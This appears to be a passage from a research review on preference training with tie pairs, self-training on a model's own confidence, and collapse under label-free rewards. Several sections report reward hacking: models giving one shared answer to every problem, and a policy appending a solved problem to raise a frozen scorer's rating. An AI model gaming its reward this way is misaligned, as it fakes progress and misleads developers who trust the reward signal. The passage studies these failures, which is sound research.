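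The experiments in *Selective Tie Learning* used 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties. In the hotel task, each tie paired the better hotel's profile with a copy that had seven spurious details from another hotel. The other task used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe responses. The researchers inserted blue diamond emojis, usually more in the safe response. They made each tie by deleting every diamond from a copy of the safe response. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

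| Test | No ties | 500 random ties | 500 widest margins | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, correlation removed | 73.4% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| Hotels, correlation reversed | 30.5% | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Diamonds, correlation removed | 71.1% | 77.5% | 81.3% | 84.0% |
| Diamonds, correlation reversed | not given | 59.3% | 68.4% | 75.5% |

Selecting a quarter of the ties by margin gave most of the benefit on hotels. Margin worked about as well as influence on hotels and better on diamonds, so the extra computation for influence scores gave no advantage here. In a single run with the larger Qwen3-4B, selected ties also worked better than random ones on both tasks.

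On test pairs with the training correlation intact, using all the ties left hotel accuracy almost unchanged (97.8% before and 97.9% after) but lowered diamond accuracy from 96.1% to 92.6%. Some loss is natural, because counting diamonds helped predict the label on those pairs. These figures measure only how often the model's implicit reward ranks two given responses correctly. Neither paper reports whether the trained models wrote better or worse text.

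Restarting from the original model also mattered. When the researchers used all 2,000 ties to continue training the policy that had already learned the shortcut, its accuracy on reversed hotels was only 80.2%. Its average squared margin on separate hotel ties rose from 27.4 to 32.8, whereas retraining from the original model reduced it to 0.48. Better accuracy on a changed test set therefore does not by itself show that a model has stopped using a feature.

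### Equal correctness, unequal confidence

Pairs of equal quality could also test whether a policy trained on confidence-built pairs rewards confidence itself. The test would use problems with known answers and pairs in which both responses are right, or both are wrong, but the starting model was more confident in one. Researchers would then check whether the trained policy's reward margin favours that response.

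Under pure sharpening, the earlier formula gives $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1+1/\beta}$, so a response's implicit reward is its log-probability under the reference model plus a constant. The margin between two correct responses then equals the difference in their log-probabilities. A policy that had learned only correctness would have a margin of zero.

Pairs with one right and one wrong response are less useful than pairs of equal quality for separating correctness from confidence. When the right response is also the more confident one, rewarding correctness and rewarding confidence both favor it. Pairs in which the wrong response is more confident do separate the two, but they are rare on tasks the model handles well, where pairs of two right answers are common.

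Neither tie-training paper runs this test or studies certainty as a feature. The CAT method described earlier uses pairs of equal correctness and takes confidence into account. But it labels the pairs by length, so it can't show whether a policy rewards certainty.

The main difficulty is that confidence is partly informative about correctness, so it isn't purely spurious. Suppose two solutions both end in the right answer, 18. One has sound reasoning and an answer-token probability of 0.95, while the other has two mistakes that cancel and a probability of 0.55. They tie if graded only on the final answer, but the more confident one is better, so preferring it isn't an error. Random labels on such pairs would teach the policy to ignore sound reasoning along with confidence. The researchers' post presents the weakening of unidentified features as an advantage of using ties, but if the ties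 are matched only on the final answer, those features could include useful ones.

Confidence is also hard to change by itself because it is computed from the response, so it can't be deleted from the text the way a diamond can. Rewording a solution can change its total log-probability without changing its reasoning, so paraphrases could serve as ties for that measure. Vote share is harder to isolate because two correct responses to a problem with one answer always have the same vote share. Only pairs of wrong answers can tie in quality and still differ in vote share.

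Even a successful correction could reduce accuracy. Suppose the more confident response is correct in 70% of the pairs that contain one right and one wrong answer. A policy with no other way to tell the answers apart would choose correctly 70% of the time by preferring confidence, but only 50% of the time once equal-quality pairs had removed that preference.

A fairer test would compare two policies trained on the same problems and sampled responses, one with confidence labels and the other with answer-key labels. The builder could measure the margin by which each policy favors the surer response in new pairs of equal correctness. Even the policy trained with the answer key might not have a margin of zero, because surer responses tend to have better reasoning. If the policy trained on confidence labels had a larger margin, that would be evidence that it had learned to reward certainty beyond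 what correctness justifies.

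## Repeated training on a model's own confidence

After a model trains on pairs built from its own confidence, it can write the responses for the next round of pairs. Prasad and colleagues ran two or three such rounds, and most of the gain came in the first. The evidence on longer loops, and on models that learn from their own confidence at every update, comes mainly from supervised training and reinforcement learning. Of the studies below, only *Know When You're Wrong* includes a DPO run, and that run used labels from known answers.

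### Five rounds of answers to the same questions

*Temperature, Not Knowledge* used supervised training. In each of five rounds, Qwen3-1.7B wrote one answer to each of 3,000 trivia questions and then trained on its own answers for two epochs. Nobody checked the answers or selected among them. After each round, the researchers tested the model on 600 multiple-choice questions from outside the training set.

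The starting model was badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 0.963 and an accuracy of 0.573. Its confidence could rise so little further that most of the change would not have shown up in raw expected calibration error. The researchers therefore calibrated the model first by temperature scaling, which divides its scores for the answer options by a constant $T$ before converting them into probabilities. With two options whose scores differ by 4, the leading option has a probability of 0.98 at $T = 1$ and 0.59 at $T = 10.5$, the average $T$ they needed. They then kept $T$ fixed and recorded how far average confidence moved away from accuracy.

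| Measure | Before training | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.573 | 0.567 |
| AUROC | 0.711 | 0.704 |
| Average confidence minus accuracy | near 0 | +0.049 |
| Accuracy on the most confident fifth of answers | 0.867 | 0.800 |

The figures after training are averages of three runs. Overall discrimination, measured by AUROC, hardly changed, but the top of the ranking got worse. About eight more of the 120 answers in the most confident fifth were wrong after training. Average precision, which gives more weight to the most confident answers, fell in all three runs, from 0.782 to 0.741 on average. A builder who relies on the model's most confident answers would therefore have slightly worse material after five rounds.

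### Where the extra confidence comes from

Training a model on its own answers doesn't have to make it more confident. Supervised training raises the log-probability of each training answer, and if the answers are exact samples from the current model, the average gradient is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

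The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model answers A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. Ignoring the learning rate, training on A raises A's score by 0.3, and training on B lowers it by 0.7. A comes up 70% of the time, so the average change in A's score is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.

If the training answers instead occur with frequencies $q$ while the model's probabilities are $p$, the average push on each option's score is $q - p$. The loop in the experiment made $q$ differ from $p$ in two ways.

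One was truncated sampling. The sampler used a top-p of 0.95, which keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.95. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.36 and 0.04, the third never appears and the other two appear with frequencies of 0.625 and 0.375. The pushes (frequency minus probability) are then +0.025, +0.015 and −0.04, so the model moves away from the unlikely token each time. When the top token alone reaches 0.95, the sampler always picks it. This happened at 73% of steps in the starting model and at 90% after five rounds, so truncation became more severe as the model grew more confident.

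The other was repetition. The zero average holds only for answers freshly sampled from the current model. After the first epoch, the model has moved towards each stored answer, and the second epoch pushes it the same way again. With enough epochs, the model would become certain of whichever answer it sampled. Over many questions like the example, it would be certain of A on 70% and of B on 30%. If A were correct each time, accuracy would stay at 70% while confidence would rise to 100%. The experiment found a mild version of this pattern.

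To separate the two causes, the researchers tracked the entropy, or spread, of the model's token probabilities on its own answers. In the standard loop, the model kept 79.5% of its entropy per round. Switching off truncation raised this to 85.6%, and training for one epoch instead of two raised it to 94.4%. Training for two epochs on half the answers kept only 88.1%, although it takes the same number of steps as one epoch on all of them, so repeating answers lowers entropy even when the amount of training is the same. With one epoch and no truncation, entropy stayed flat in the only run, as the derivation predicts. That run also left the model underconfident by 0.073 on the multiple-choice test, so stable entropy on a model's own answers doesn't guarantee stable calibration elsewhere.

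Selecting answers by confidence can also make $q$ differ from $p$. In one run, the researchers kept only the more confident half of the answers in each round, and the model ended up overconfident by 0.046. After training on a random half for the same number of steps, confidence was 0.003 below accuracy. Training on the full set had left the model overconfident by 0.049, so selecting by confidence cancelled the benefit of using fewer answers. It didn't noticeably hurt discrimination, with an AUROC of 0.725 against 0.721 for the random half.

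A filter that leaves only confident examples can also stop a model from learning to express doubt. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) used one round of supervised training to teach Gemma 3 4B to state its confidence. The target for each question depended on how many of ten sampled answers were correct. A filter kept only questions where the most common answer was right, so nearly all the remaining targets were high. With the filter, training lowered the AUROC of the model's stated confidence from 0.554 to 0.509. Without it, the AUROC rose to 0.774, although the model stated either 5% or 95% almost every time. Preference pairs built from a model's own confidence still include less confident responses, but only as the rejected ones.

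### Resetting confidence without labels

Because most of the damage in the five-round experiment was a general rise in confidence, one number per round could undo most of it. The researchers chose a new temperature $T_g$ after round $g$ so that the model's average entropy over the test questions matched that of the calibrated starting model:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H\!\left(\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z_i^{(g)}}{T_g}\right)\right) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H\!\left(\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z_i^{(0)}}{T_0}\right)\right)$$

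Here $z_i^{(g)}$ is the list of scores for the options of question $i$ after round $g$, $N$ is the number of questions, $H$ is entropy and $T_0$ is the original temperature. The equation doesn't use the correct answers, though finding $T_0$ requires some labelled questions.

In the standard loop, the drift in confidence was still too small for recalibration by entropy matching to matter. ECE was 0.090 with or without it, and refitting the temperature with labels gave 0.089. Entropy matching helped more where confidence had drifted further. Training with a focal loss, which gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts confidently, raised AUROC to 0.742 but left the model underconfident by 0.132. Entropy matching then cut ECE from 0.147 to 0.094, close to the 0.091 from refitting with labels.

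Matching the old entropy is reasonable only if the old level of confidence is still appropriate. It was reasonable here because accuracy barely changed. If preference training raised accuracy from 57% to 75%, the same correction would hold confidence near 57% and make the model underconfident. The correction also can't repair the ranking among the most confident answers.

### Correct labels under three kinds of training

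*Know When You're Wrong* compares supervised training, reinforcement learning and DPO by applying each to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using the same questions with known answers. On four classification tasks, confidence is the probability of the label the model chose. On GSM8K and two versions of TriviaQA, it is the probability of "Yes" when the model judges whether its own answer is correct. The table gives averages over the seven tasks.

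| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 78.18% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised | 82.00% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.58% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.28% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning and DPO degrade confidence, but ECE fell under both. The table does show that supervised training was much better for calibration. Some of the improvement under the other two probably came from higher accuracy alone. If average confidence had stayed the same, the extra correct answers would account for about 0.024 of the 0.028 drop in ECE under reinforcement learning and 0.031 of the 0.046 drop under DPO. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show what either method would do to a well-calibrated model.

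Suppose "yes" is correct for 60% of questions that look alike to the model. In supervised training, the loss is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, and raising the probability further increases the loss. DPO's loss depends only on changes relative to the reference model, so it doesn't tie a probability to how often an answer is correct.

DPO lowered average AUROC, but nearly all of the drop came from GSM8K, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. The average across the other six tasks stayed at 0.81. The rejected responses for both GSM8K and TriviaQA were empty strings. A policy can satisfy such pairs by making empty responses less likely, without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The empty strings may not fully explain the drop, because the self-judgment examples used real wrong labels and AUROC rose on the basic TriviaQA test. Still, this result is weak evidence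 about pairs of two complete answers. Van Niekerk and colleagues ran a comparison closer to ordinary use, in which DPO usually worsened ECE and PPO usually improved it.

### Confidence as a reward at every update

In online reinforcement learning, the model's confidence can serve directly as the reward, without preference pairs. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method, Intuitor. It uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a problem, then makes those with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable. Intuitor's reward is the model's self-certainty, recalculated with the current model at each update.

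The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B after training on MATH problems with three different rewards. LiveCodeBench tests code writing, and CRUXEval tests whether a model can predict the output of short programs.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Known answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
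| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Training with self-certainty gave slightly worse results on mathematics than training with known answers, but better results on code. Self-certainty also separated the model's correct MATH answers from its incorrect ones better after this training than after training with known answers. Overall certainty rose, but self-certainty isn't a probability, so this result doesn't measure calibration.

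Format learning was a large part of the gain for at least one model. Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K. It scored so low before training because it produced repetitive nonsense when given a chat prompt, and a model doesn't learn that much arithmetic from 7,500 problems without answers. The gains were smaller for models that had already learned to follow instructions. On MATH, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct went from 43.6% to 47.6%, and a supervised version of OLMo-2-7B went from 30.2% to 37.2%. With known answers, training brought them to 49.4% and 37.4%, respectively.

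Other confidence rewards failed in the same setting. Responses quickly shrank and accuracy collapsed when the reward was total log-probability, while average log-probability made responses too long and training unstable. Both outcomes follow from how these measures depend on response length, and an online method lets the policy exploit that dependence again at every update.

### Agreement rises while accuracy falls

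In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 responses to each problem. A response earned a reward of 1 if it gave the most common answer and 0 otherwise. When the model trained on DAPO, a set of 17,398 mathematics problems, its accuracy on three held-out competition sets at first rose about as fast as it did with rewards based on known answers. Accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed. Each update used 16 problems, so the peak came after about 6,400 to 9,600 problems, before the model had gone through the set once.

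When the model collapsed, the reward and the model's KL divergence from its starting point jumped at the same time, and held-out accuracy fell. A developer without an answer key could watch for the two jumps, because measuring reward and KL divergence requires no labels. After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random tokens followed by almost the same final answer to every problem.

The reasoning can also stay intact while only the final answer collapses. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes Qwen2.5-3B after 846 updates on science questions with a vote reward. The model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel, then answered 0. All its samples agreed on 0, so both responses earned the full reward.

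Sharpening the answer distribution for each question separately can't explain the collapse, because it would leave accuracy at the level of the starting model's majority vote. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that training on votes moves all the probability to the initial majority answer, but their proof assumes that the majority answer never changes. In a collapse it does change, because the reward is based on agreement among responses to the same problem, and a model can maximize it by giving the same answer to every problem.

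He et al. tested five confidence rewards with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Accuracy rose and then fell with all of them. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses too short, while rewarding low token entropy or high average log-probability led to repetition. The rewards based on votes and self-certainty lasted longest. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed at around 1,000 updates, or about four passes through the data.

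The starting model strongly affected how soon training collapsed. With vote rewards, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within 40 updates and Qwen2.5-1.5B within 200, while a Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs did not collapse during the run. He et al. date collapse to the update where fewer than 1% of rewards match those an answer key would give. They found that models that collapsed later also gained more from training with known answers. They say this test requires no labels, but as defined it needs known answers to check the rewards against.

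Over 600 updates, the model stayed stable when trained on 32 or 128 problems and collapsed when trained on 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a model can settle on a separate answer for each of a few problems, after which it has nothing more to learn from the reward. With a steady supply of new problems, training keeps rewarding any shortcut that works on all of them.

### Fixed answers and fixed scorers

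Shafayat and colleagues could also stop the collapse by taking the votes once, from the starting model, and training on those fixed answers. Accuracy then stayed stable at about the online method's peak. Zhao and colleagues found the reverse with self-certainty. When the frozen starting model scored the responses, the policy learned after about 100 updates to append an already solved problem to its answer, which raised its score while accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen during their runs when the current model scored the responses.

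The results probably differ because each study held something different fixed. A stored answer of 18 rewards only responses that end in 18, and extra text doesn't help. A frozen scorer rates anything the policy writes, so the policy can search for text that the scorer overrates. Preference pairs are closer to stored answers, because the responses and labels are fixed before training. One round of DPO on vote pairs therefore can't reward a newly discovered universal answer. Building new pairs after each round brings back some of that risk, because the drifting model then writes the responses and determines the labels.

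More recent methods try to base the reward on more than agreement or average certainty. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also uses answers to a rephrased version of each question. Its vote accuracy stayed stable on three Qwen models, while ordinary voting led to a sharp decline on the same models. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) compares responses at several levels of token certainty instead of rewarding the mean.

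*Learning from Self-Generated Responses* (Pan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to attempts in which the model was uncertain. It also gives more weight to attempts that a frozen copy of the starting model rates highly and confidently. The training method is online self-distillation, in which the model learns to match predictions it makes after seeing its own completed attempt. Average accuracy over eleven benchmarks rose by 8.9 points for Qwen3-4B and 2.1 for Qwen3-8B. The 4B model still outperformed every rival method after 300 updates, but that is too few to rule out a collapse like the one at 1,000.

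### Rewards that contain no information

In one experiment, He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems chosen because its majority answer was wrong on nearly all of them, and its accuracy on two held-out mathematics tests still improved. If training towards wrong answers can raise scores, the early gains from training on confidence don't show that the confidence was informative.

Random rewards provide a stricter control. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses at random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of noisy rewards, this raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on correct answers. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. Most of Qwen's gain also disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition test.

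Researchers still disagree about why random rewards can improve a model. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, the rule that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.05 can rise only to 0.06, while a token at 0.9 never reaches the upper limit because its probability can't exceed 1. Random rewards may therefore favour what the model already tends to do, which for this Qwen model includes solving problems in the style of computer code. But *Checking the Checkers* cites work that finds the clipping effect too small to explain the improvement and reports gains from random rewards in non-Qwen models too. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes entropy and doesn't provide a useful learning signal.

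Another explanation is that the model had seen the test problems in training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

The prompt may also matter. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that a prompt can elicit useful behaviour, which random updates then sometimes reinforce.

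Given these results, confidence studies that use only Qwen models should show larger gains than random rewards produce. On MATH-500, random rewards gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B about 74% of the gain from correct rewards. Shafayat and colleagues used the same model and reached 75% of the performance of training with known answers on DAPO. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because the tests differ, and theirs include AIME 2025, where random rewards did little. But without a random-reward run on the same tests, it's unclear how much of their gain came from the votes.

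Intuitor has better controls. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with random rewards in the same setup, its performance fell severely, so the model's gains from self-certainty weren't ones that any reward would produce. Their Llama and OLMo results also make contamination specific to Qwen an unlikely explanation. Prasad and colleagues used Llama models for their main experiments with vote pairs, which also avoids the Qwen problem but doesn't rule out format learning.

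An equivalent control for preference pairs keeps the same responses but assigns the chosen and rejected labels by coin toss. DPO has no clipping, and the updates from random labels cancel out on average at the start of training, as in tie training. If accuracy still rose as much as with confidence labels, the improvement would have to come from something other than the labels.
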